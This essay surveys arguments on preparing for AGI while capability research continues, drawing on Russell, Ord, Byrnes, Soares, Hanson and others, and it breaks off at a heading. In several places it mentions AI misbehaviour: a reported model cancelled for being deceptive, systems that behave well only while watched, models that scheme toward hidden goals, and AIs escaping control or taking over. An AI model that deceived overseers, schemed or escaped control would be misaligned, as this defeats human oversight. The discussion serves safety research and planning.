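# Preparing for the success of AGI while capability research continues

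## What does it mean to ask "what if we succeed?" about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Building one has been the long-term aim of AI research since the field began. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its pioneers, predicted in 1957 that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Researchers have since put most of their effort into building AGI and much less into preparing for its arrival, which includes working out how to keep such a system doing what its makers want, who may build or run one, and how it would affect everyone else.

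Four other terms come up constantly in that work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise, so a system that behaves well only while someone is watching is not aligned. AI governance covers the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that decide how people build and use AI.

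Neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to arrive on an identifiable day. Machine abilities advance unevenly, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *If We Succeed* (2022). A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. By the time a system could do every kind of human thinking, it would already be far ahead of people in many of them, because computers have such an advantage in speed, memory and the amount they can read. If that is right, anyone counting on an interval between AGI and superintelligence may have less time than the two definitions suggest.

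### Where the question comes from

Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he took his question from a scene in David Lodge's campus novel *Small World*. An aspiring literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The panellists are caught off guard, because they had cared more about the argument than about the truth. Russell thought the leading figures in AI would do no better if asked, "What if you succeed?"

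Russell and Peter Norvig then put a version of the question into their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The final section of the first edition, published in 1995, is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" By Russell's account, it points to possible good and bad outcomes and reaches no firm conclusions. That fits how he remembers the period. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, he says that in 1994 the benefits and drawbacks made "a fairly balanced picture". The textbook raised the question early, but it would be a mistake to read the later warnings back into it.

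When the third edition came out in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, though Russell says few of them were mainstream AI researchers. By 2013 he had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and he took it to a panel at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *The Future of AI*, his slides for the panel, made it a question about planning as well as speculation by adding questions that the textbook title leaves out: whether anyone can affect the path AI takes, whether the solutions are technical or social, and "What should we do now?"

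Alan Turing had reached a bleaker answer some sixty years earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machine thinking had started it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In Russell's reconstruction of the reasoning, people have power over other species because they are more intelligent, and once they build systems more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are.

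Russell asks what would have to change for Turing's prediction to turn out false. He traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. In one of his examples, a system told to prevent climate change gets rid of the people who cause it. A competent system with an incomplete objective could do this without malice or consciousness.

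Russell's alternative is what he calls an assistance game. The machine's job is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what the human says, does and doesn't do. Under certain assumptions, such a machine is provably never worse off, by its own measure, for letting the human switch it off, because the human reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwanted. Real people complicate the proof because they act against their own preferences, disagree with one another, and change their preferences, sometimes under the machine's influence. Russell said in 2024 that systems of this kind were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

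### The objection to "making AI safe"

In *AI*, a short talk subtitled "What If We Succeed?", Russell (2024) told an audience of safety researchers that the phrase "making AI safe" is a "conceptual trap", because it suggests that AI systems turn up from somewhere and the safety community's job is to fix them. He compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and humanity having to make whatever was inside harmless. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, out of parts they understand, as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear power stations.

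The complaint is partly about timing, since work that begins once AGI is running comes too late to shape its design. In the same talk, Russell also objected that companies had picked a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence safety statements. Large language models learn by imitating people, and he expects them to pick up human goals and pursue those goals for themselves. On this view, a laboratory that starts safety work today, on today's models, is still in the position of the people walking round the spaceship.

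How much of this to accept depends on whether present systems are the basis for AGI, and Norvig and Russell, who wrote the textbook together, disagree about that. Norvig thinks researchers have already found the basic template of AGI, much as the Wright brothers had found the basic template of the aeroplane. Russell thinks many basic concepts are missing and language models may be a detour. If Norvig is right, AGI will descend from present systems, so testing and correcting them directly prepares for it. If Russell is right, much of that work may not carry over, and the time would be better spent developing a different kind of system. Both views support starting early, though on different work.

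### Three things that success can mean

"Succeed" can mean that developers build AGI, that the AGI they build is aligned, or that the world goes well afterwards. People easily confuse these three claims, but an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

Building AGI is the success that the field has always pursued and that investors pay for. Russell roughly estimates its value by supposing that AGI raised everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 divided by 0.05), if the gain is immediate and permanent. If it took twenty years to phase in, the figure would fall to $6.8 quadrillion. Both figures are far larger than what anyone has spent on AI, and Russell uses the estimate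 to explain why the momentum looks unstoppable to him. Neither figure accounts for whether the system would do as its owners wish.

Alignment supplies that, but Russell argues that humanity is not necessarily "home free" even if researchers overcome every technical obstacle. One of his reasons is that people may lose the ability to manage without the machines. Aligned systems might run farms, power grids and public offices better than people can, and offer to stand back so that people keep their skills. But exertion is tiring, so people ask for a slightly more helpful version, and later for another. Each version does what its users intend, yet eventually nobody can run anything without the machines, an outcome that people today would call undesirable and that E. M. Forster imagined in *The Machine Stops* in 1909.

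Defining alignment narrowly, as a system pursuing what its developers or users intend, keeps it separate from questions about law, institutions and shared habits that engineers have not addressed. Someone could argue for a broader definition, under which a system whose help leaves people helpless was never aligned. Russell's definition leaves room for this, since he wants machines to serve people's preferences about the whole future and not only their requests. But if "aligned" comes to mean "everything turns out well", a claim to have solved alignment would imply that those other questions had been settled too.

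Aligning one system is also not enough, because the state of the world depends on all of them. Russell imagines a villain who removes the safeguards from a sound design, and he notes that the record of controlling malicious software gives little reason for optimism. Companies, elites or countries might hoard aligned AI and its benefits. People do not even fully agree on what a good outcome would be. The futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec suggested that humanity's own preservation may matter less once it has created a higher intelligence. Russell rejects the idea, as most people would, but it shows that the last kind of success includes a choice of values that alignment research cannot make.

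### Why the question is practical in late 2026

In 2022 Russell was still careful to say that general-purpose AI was not close. Henshall profiled him for *TIME* a year later and found him more worried. Russell said it mattered whether real general-purpose AI or the knowledge of how to make it safe came first, and he now thought it much more likely that the AI would come first.

Four reports from 2026 show how much the discussion has changed. In February, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Russell's warning that the largest technology companies were gambling recklessly with the future of the species. In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* explained why some experts were alarmed as AI advanced rapidly. That autumn, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra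 because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported that Bengio, whose research helped make generative AI possible, was worried that society is not ready for what is coming.

Three of these are expert opinion, and experts have been wrong about AI in both directions. The cancelled model is more concrete evidence. OpenAI had a system capable enough to schedule for release before it had one it could trust, and Russell feared the same order of events on a larger scale. The case also slightly weakens his spaceship comparison, because people examined a finished system and found the fault. But finding the fault didn't fix it, and OpenAI discarded the model.

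### Three broad strategies

If capability research is moving quickly and much of the alignment and governance work is unfinished, there are three broad ways to respond, which differ in what they postpone.

Under parallel preparation, researchers and governments do the alignment and governance work for AGI while capability research continues. Russell takes this position in his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, in reply to the charge that people with his concerns are Luddites. He writes that the goal "is not to stop AI research" but to let it continue by ensuring that its results are beneficial. He thinks this should be as ordinary a part of AI as containment is of fusion research. He adds that the problem of control will be easier the sooner people start on it. This claim depends on assumptions about how long such work takes and how much of it can be done in advance.

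Researchers could also leave the safety work until AGI is close, when they would know what kind of system they were dealing with and could use much stronger AI to help them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "endgame safety" for safety work that people do only when powerful AGI is about to exist or already exists. Even if few people argue for waiting, it happens by default wherever nobody funds the earlier work.

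The remaining strategy is to stop capability research first and resume it when the safety work is done. The best-known recent proposal of this kind, the Statement on Superintelligence, is narrower and would leave most other AI research alone. Organised in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures within about a month of the statement's release on 22 October.

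Russell signed it too, which seems at odds with the slides. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he explains that the proposal simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction, and that he does not consider it a ban "in the usual sense". He may have changed his mind, or he may hold the same position under greater pressure. Either way, the strategies are more compatible than they look. The prohibition ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe, and they cannot agree on that unless somebody does the alignment research in the meantime. A person can therefore prepare for AGI while hoping for a halt. Other proposals would slow capability research without stopping it.

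Preparing for AGI while capability research continues creates a dilemma for individual researchers, because designing a safe AGI requires ideas about how an AGI could work. Publishing such an idea may help others make AGI safe, but it may also help others build it sooner.

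## Why start before anyone knows how AGI will be built?

Researchers face that dilemma only if they begin work on AGI safety before anyone has an AGI to examine. The case for beginning that early has four premises:

1. AGI may arrive before people have finished the work of making it safe.
2. Some of that work takes calendar time, which nobody can make up later with more money or staff.
3. People can do useful parts of the work now.
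4. Doing those parts now does not cause enough harm to cancel the gain.

None of these premises requires a confident forecast that AGI is near. The harm in question is mostly that safety research might speed up AGI, and whether it does is a separate dispute. The other three premises are about time, and the argument needs all three. Someone might reject one of them because they expect AGI to be centuries away, think a large enough team could do all the work in the final year, or doubt that anyone can make an unknown machine safe.

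### Ord's reasons to wait and to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. The paper covers threats to humanity's long-term survival in general, with AI as the main example.

His reason for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the less clearly people can see what form it will take or what would stop it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the biggest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had waited, she could have chosen better, so an hour of work would be worth more the later it came, all else being equal.

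Ord then describes four effects that can make early work more valuable. Course setting means finding that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more work the earlier it happens. Self-improvement is any lasting gain in ability, such as from earning a degree or running an organisation better, and people who improve early have longer to use what they gain. Growth is work that produces more workers or money later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could yield a hundred hours of work, but only until the movement has reached most of those who would readily join. Jobs have serial depth when their stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding people speeds up such a job less and less, so it has to start sooner.

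He was least sure about serial depth. He agreed that nobody should leave all the research until the last possible year. But the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he could not say whether the benefit of starting early outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord's essay was only partly an argument for starting. He wanted people to spend the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks to later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also thought it quite plausible that an hour spent on growth or better direction would produce ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, growth beats immediate research by a factor of a hundred. Ord didn't derive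 either number and said that quantitative models might change the picture, so the figures mainly show how much he thought timing could matter.

Ord made exceptions for early research that helps people choose a direction, wins academic respect or keeps a movement interested. A reader who commented on his essay in 2014 thought these exceptions covered a great deal. The reader wrote that talk about research attracts people who like to talk, so interesting research is a better way to attract people who want to do it. The reader added that people learn things from concrete work that they don't learn from planning, and that a movement that postpones its real work may disband before starting it. If the reader is right, Ord drew too sharp a line between research and growth.

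### Twelve years later

Ord's advice depended on how far away AGI was. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in which the median year for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, it was 2050. Ord called the remaining time, roughly 25 to 35 years, a long time, but another reader questioned whether it was.

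Twelve of those years have now passed. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a higher bar than human-level AI, yet the date is slightly earlier than the one he took from the survey. The time left has changed more, falling from about 25 years to 12. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100.

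The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, whom Ord cites as an example of long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. On any of these views, AGI may arrive before the safety work is finished, especially since nobody knows how long that work will take.

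A shorter horizon also changes the balance between Ord's effects. Growth has less time to compound. At 10 per cent a year, one unit of early effort grows to about 17 units over 30 years, but only 3 over 12 years and 1.6 over 5. Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can now study capable systems, though AGI may not develop from those systems. Both changes make direct research more attractive than it was in 2014. Ord now adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now.

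In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, brought back Ord's essay and asked whether the movement had made good use of the decade since. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and they have funded much of the work on AI risk. Tremlett's poll asked whether they should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One respondent thought so, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and because other work had repeatedly drained its best sources of growth. Another thought more investment in growth might have been worthwhile. A third based their answer largely on the view that people who expect AGI soon dominate the discussion more than their forecasts justify. Three comments are little evidence about a decade, but the third shows that the answer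 still depends on forecasts, since a person who still expects a long wait will judge the past decade's investments differently from one who expects AGI in 2028.

### What researchers lose by arriving late

Steven Byrnes, who coined the term "endgame safety", accepts that some safety work has to wait. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before it exists. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), he objects to two conclusions people draw from this.

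Byrnes rejects the argument that everyone should hurry to the endgame because endgame safety matters so much. He says the endgame will come anyway, and that bringing it forward by some number of years has the same effect as making every safety researcher hibernate for those years. It would be better, he argues, for them to work through those years and continue afterwards.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom Byrnes had cited, objected that hardly anyone believes this. Byrnes had given an essay by Kaj Sotala as an example, but Sotala had claimed that capability research now would lengthen the period in which alignment research is more effective. Shah thought that refuting a position few people hold would mainly make those who already agreed with Byrnes more confident. Byrnes maintained that some people do reason this way, but he rewrote the passage and regretted its tone.

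The revised version addresses a better argument, about computing power. If a lack of ideas is holding AGI back, computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime, and whoever finds the missing idea can run it at enormous scale straight away. Researchers call this a computing overhang. Reaching the endgame sooner, with less computing power in reserve, might make it slower and less frantic. Byrnes considers this argument fragile because it relies on guessing the order in which obstacles will come, and he thinks a massive overhang already exists. He may be right, but his hibernation comparison doesn't answer the argument, because it treats all years as equally useful, while his opponents think late years are worth more.

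Another commenter gave a different reason for haste. If three companies have the most powerful models and one of them focuses on safety, perhaps a third of the research that AI systems do will be safety research. Two years later there might be eight such companies, and the share might be an eighth. This argument holds only if AI systems can do useful safety research before they become dangerous. A commenter who agreed with Byrnes conceded that alignment needs some progress in capability. If machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn, but the commenter thought the field was very far from that limit.

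Byrnes also argues against saving resources for researchers in the endgame. They may have early versions of AGI to test, and he agrees that they will know more about how it works, but he argues that they will be worse off in most other ways. If they don't deploy their AGI soon, somebody less careful probably will. They cannot go ten times faster by hiring ten times as many people, because the extra recruits will be less competent or will need training. If safety requires elaborate supporting tools, somebody has to design, build and debug them. Delaying AGI will also be harder by then, because a growing number of powerful actors will see a sprint for it as feasible.

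Ideas also need time to spread. Byrnes points out that evolution and plate tectonics gained general acceptance only gradually, and he thinks this required the last opponents to die and a new generation to replace them. So even a correct theory of alignment might arrive too late to persuade the people running the leading projects.

Seeing a problem also doesn't tell researchers how to solve it. They might have an early AGI that reliably deceives people and still not know what to do. They might apply a patch that makes it better at avoiding detection, or conclude that the whole approach is wrong when they have no time to start again. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this argument, because finding the deception did not fix it. It also counts slightly against Byrnes, because competition did not stop OpenAI from cancelling the model. Several of his points depend on how severe the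 race is, and they would be weaker if the leading developer had a long lead or governments imposed a delay.

One of his reasons is that early findings about safety can influence which kind of AGI people decide to build. Once everyone knows one route and has nearly completed it, a safer alternative would struggle to catch up. This reason doesn't depend on a race in the final months. It applies the idea of differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024) describes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* as reducing the development of dangerous technologies while accelerating those that enhance safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. People who hold this view can welcome technology in general while caring about the order in which technologies arrive.

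This idea is easy to abuse. A researcher can claim that a project is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capability. Most of the supposed benefit lies in the future, so people can reach whatever answer suits them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the argument even when someone makes the comparison honestly, because he thinks it measures the wrong thing.

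### How much of the work is serial?

Soares makes his point with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but extra help can't shorten any of them. If everyone starts today and AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare.

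Suppose that a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. Although the project delivers 90 per cent of the research, measured in person-years, AGI now arrives in 24 years, one year before anyone can finish the long chunks. In the model, the AGI is then unaligned, when it would have been aligned without the project.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that each serial chunk takes 25 years. If each of the four took three years, the researchers could finish them with 21 years to spare even after the acceleration, and the parallel work would be the only constraint. In 26 years one researcher can complete five of the five-year chunks, so 36 people could do all 180. In 24 years one researcher can complete only four, so the job would need 45 people. Needing nine more researchers is a small drawback if the project does the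 whole 900 person-years, so the trade Soares calls fatal would be an excellent one.

Short chunks do not make acceleration harmless, though, if AGI is close:

| Length of each serial chunk | Time until AGI | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 26 years | 1 |
| 25 years | 24 years | −1 |
| 3 years | 26 years | 23 |
| 3 years | 24 years | 21 |
| 3 years | 4 years | 1 |
| 3 years | 2 years | −1 |

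With AGI four years away, losing two years is as damaging to a three-year chunk of sequential work as it was to a 25-year chunk in the original model. The damage depends on how long the longest chain of dependent steps is relative to the time left.

Nobody has measured that chain, so Soares argues from the history of science. In his view, fields are built up around subtly bad concepts, and it takes a generation raised on those concepts to replace them. Some advances, such as Einstein's general relativity, also seem to him to need one person thinking for years. If alignment has to go through several such rounds, even 25 years is fast. He admits that his real picture is more complicated than the model, and that other alignment work is easier to do in parallel. For example, many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI systems at once, but a theory of how minds pursue goals is much harder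 to divide up. Anyone who thinks good engineering would be enough without such a theory, at least for the first AGI systems, therefore has less reason to accept the 25 years.

Soares is also pessimistic because he thinks alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team of skilled researchers four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction. He thinks the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and several others hardly speed one another up. Assistants and colleagues might make one such person twice as fast. He has tried and failed to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, though he allows that others might succeed. If every direction took 30 years to produce an answer, recruiting more people to lead new ones would not produce it any sooner.

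That last step assumes that all the directions would take equally long, and Soares concedes that they wouldn't. Suppose instead that each would take between 10 and 50 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. One researcher would still expect to take 30 years, but if three start together, the expected wait for the first success falls to 20 years, and with seven it falls to 15. So researchers who never help each other can still shorten the wait, provided their approaches really differ. Each additional researcher shortens it by less, and adding researchers doesn't help if none of the approaches works.

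Christiano disagrees about how much people can learn by experiment. In 2022 he argued that even if the first attempt to align a truly dangerous system has to work, it doesn't follow that nobody can learn much from earlier failures. He accepted the danger of the first attempt but thought researchers could learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. If he is right, alignment is more like an ordinary experimental science, in which groups test different ideas and build on one another's results. Soares also considers work close to experiment easier to do in parallel, so the two disagree about how much of alignment such work can settle. Neither has decisive evidence. Soares's claim about stacking is based on his knowledge of a small field, and it may describe that field's early years better than its later ones.

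Ord's forecast gives a rough way to choose between starting now and waiting, even without knowing how AGI will be built. On his figures, a three-year project has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives if it starts now, and about an 80 per cent chance if it starts in two years. Starting now therefore has a modest advantage, but waiting is better if it would improve the work by more than 12.5 per cent (0.9 divided by 0.8 is 1.125). In 2014 Ord thought waiting might improve specific research tenfold, which is far above that threshold.

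The risk of finishing late is therefore not enough reason by itself to start every project now. Byrnes's hibernation comparison provides another reason, which is that researchers can't save two years of their lives for later the way a funder can save money. If they don't work on alignment in that time, they will do something else, and the field will later lack the knowledge and students they would have produced. The case for starting now is thus stronger for researchers' time than for money, and strongest for work that must be done before other work can begin. The case is different for a chunk of work that takes 25 years, because on Ord's forecast transformative AI will more likely than not arrive before anyone could finish it, even if they started today.

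### The objection that it is too early

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most of this effort is premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He says creating a field for these problems then would have been silly, because people should build up a field only just before they need it. He also argues that useful work on future problems usually starts from a concrete design, and that anyone who waits will know more and have more to spend. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he adds that detailed knowledge of how systems perform real tasks has usually been the key to controlling them.

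Hanson would make an exception if progress in AI were very lumpy, meaning that much of it came in a few large jumps. AGI might then appear suddenly in one place, and people would have to prepare in advance because they could never tell how long they had. He doubts that progress will be this lumpy, because most innovation consists of many small improvements, as seen in the performance of the best locomotives over time and in how often researchers cite one another's papers. He expects problems with AI to become apparent while people can still deal with them.

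The analogy with the year 1000 depends on a gap of a thousand years, as Hanson more or less acknowledges. He says field-building makes sense when the time it takes roughly matches the time left. In 2019 he put AGI at least a century away and said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was close. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord notes that in February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI. He sets the bar higher, but can no longer call the claim absurd.

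Fields also take time to become useful. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Someone who waited for governments to ask would have started several years too late to provide it. By Hanson's test, it stopped being too early to work on AI safety some time ago, unless AGI is still a century away.

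Lumpiness also matters less than he suggests, because Soares's model includes no sudden jump. AGI could approach steadily and visibly and still arrive before researchers had finished a long chain of dependent steps.

Hanson has a stronger case when he asks for concrete designs. Language models give researchers one to study, though Russell doubts whether they lead to AGI. Hanson also worries that years of public alarm will teach people to dismiss the danger before it becomes acute. Ord has a similar concern, and expects some people to treat *AI 2027* as a failed prediction once that year has passed, although it was meant as an illustration. People can prepare early without announcing that AGI is imminent, and confusing the two can make later warnings easier to dismiss.

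A second group of sceptics expects AI to change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three steps that each take time: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, though earlier technologies also took a long time to change how people worked.

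Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform society over decades. They see no need to plan for the world beyond that. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. They are also wary of drastic measures to control superintelligence, because they think these measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

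Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology has stayed prominent. They said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they would expand it into a book, to be ready in late 2026 and published in 2027. In May, Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *AI is not normal technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies.

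The important disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so slow adoption gives society time to respond however fast the methods improve. Slow adoption protects people much less if a system can do serious harm from inside the company that built it, or after only a few organisations have begun to use it. Factories had to be rebuilt before electricity could raise output, but that history offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks an AI could escape its developers' control, because such an AI could do harm before most firms had adopted it.

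Even so, the two Princeton researchers do recommend action. On catastrophic risks, the slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* talk read, "We have work to do but we're on track." They want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about AI and to make society more resilient. According to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their recommendations include measures that help whatever course AI takes. They therefore agree with the people they criticise on some of what to do now, though for different reasons.

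### Choosing work without knowing the design or the date

People can prepare for AGI before they know how it will be built by choosing work that would be useful for several kinds of AGI. Byrnes points to long lists of open problems that researchers can already tackle. Many are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer. Another is how to get a system to report what it actually knows, even when people would prefer a different answer. A solution developed on language models might need a lot of adaptation for another kind of AGI, but the problem would remain. Where the right approach depends on an unknown feature of AGI, Byrnes suggests making a plan for each possibility.

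Work on agreements between countries depends even less on how AGI is designed. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, but each had to be able to verify the other's cuts. Someone eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could photograph them. Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. He suspects that many of those who now think an AI agreement is impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question.

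Plans should also cover the whole range of credible dates for AGI rather than just one, which is Ord's main advice in *Broad Timelines*. A government minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to choose the forecast that requires the least work. Ord compares the situation to that of a mayor whose town lies beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect it in ten years or more. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and should also start on earthworks that could divert the lava if it erupts later. The mayor shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the eruption begins.

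Some preparation, such as an evacuation plan, brings benefits quickly. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do much more of this kind of work for AI, since they would be least prepared if AGI came soon. He thinks people who already specialise in AI risk may instead be neglecting projects that need five years or more. A book, for instance, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book loses only a fifth of its expected value. In the conversation with Wiblin, Ord says that even losing half would be acceptable for a project with ten times the impact of the quicker alternatives.

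The same arithmetic can support the opposite choice. Someone who gives transformative AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving within five years would keep only a fifth of the book's value. One critic of Ord's advice also thinks that work aimed at an early AGI will still be fairly useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late AGI tends to be less useful if it comes early. That seems right for testing methods and emergency plans, but less convincing for work tied to current politicians and companies, most of which may have changed by 2035.

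Ord proposes dividing the work among people, so that nobody has to prepare for every possible arrival date. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AGI might arrive in two. But laboratories, funders and career advisers all follow the same news, so after an impressive new model they may all switch to projects that last a year, leaving nobody to work on those that take ten.

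## What do alignment plans contain, and can AI do most of the work?

Preparation for AGI is easier to divide up with a plan for finishing the whole job, and three safety researchers have each tried to write one. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) about what Anthropic or a similar company would have to accomplish. In January 2025 Joshua Clymer published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. The same month, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *What's the short timeline plan?*, partly to provoke others into writing better plans. None of the three is company policy, and Bowman expects most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few of his major points.

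All three plans rely on people building an AI system that is good at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. The system then does most of the remaining research, so people do not have to work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence. Bowman calls this period "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". Most of the detail in the plans covers what people must have ready before it starts.

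### What people have to do first

Bowman divides the years ahead into three chapters, according to how capable the best models are. Chapter 1 lasts until what he calls transformative AI, which is roughly AGI and could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. Most of a developer's safety work falls in this chapter. The developer has to stay close to the frontier of capability so that its safety researchers have access to the latest systems. It also has to get alignment training largely right for the earliest AGI systems, and build safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a system tried to cause it. Bowman accepts some risk of misalignment at this stage because nobody would yet trust the systems with the most important decisions.

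Much of the rest of Chapter 1 is about proving the work to outsiders. Developers write safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. They also build tests for dangers that have not appeared yet, protect their models against all but the most sophisticated state attackers, and prepare for a possible pause. Bowman proposes judging a company's safety policy by what would happen if a rival adopted it and put someone in charge of it who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. Under a good policy, the rival would still behave safely, or would at least fail in a way that everyone could see.

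Hobbhahn has a shorter list because he assumes less time. His median forecast was that by 2027 an AI system could replace a top researcher at an AI laboratory. He plans for a company that will accept no more than three months' delay, and he assumes no major breakthrough in alignment. He thinks such a company should keep its systems reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects why the systems act as they do, even if this makes ordinary uses cost twice as much and high-stakes uses five times as much. The company should also monitor that reasoning closely, tighten security, and learn when and why models scheme, or pursue a hidden goal. Better alignment training and fundamental research come lower on his list. He compares the plan to putting brakes on a car before anyone has thought about airbags or seat belts.

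Clymer wants Magma to spend most of its safety budget on future dangers, because he thinks the extreme risks from present systems are low. He ranks possible preparations by how much they improve safety for the resources they take, whether other developers could use them, and how much they benefit from an early start. He ranks three highest: making the risks widely known, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI, and preparing extreme security. Security ranks high partly because some of it takes a long time to put in place. For example, chip makers would have to design protective features and harden them before production. He gives a low rank to defending the world against other people's dangerous AI, because he expects any AI powerful enough to help with that defence to need little preparation from people.

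### Should a developer speed up first?

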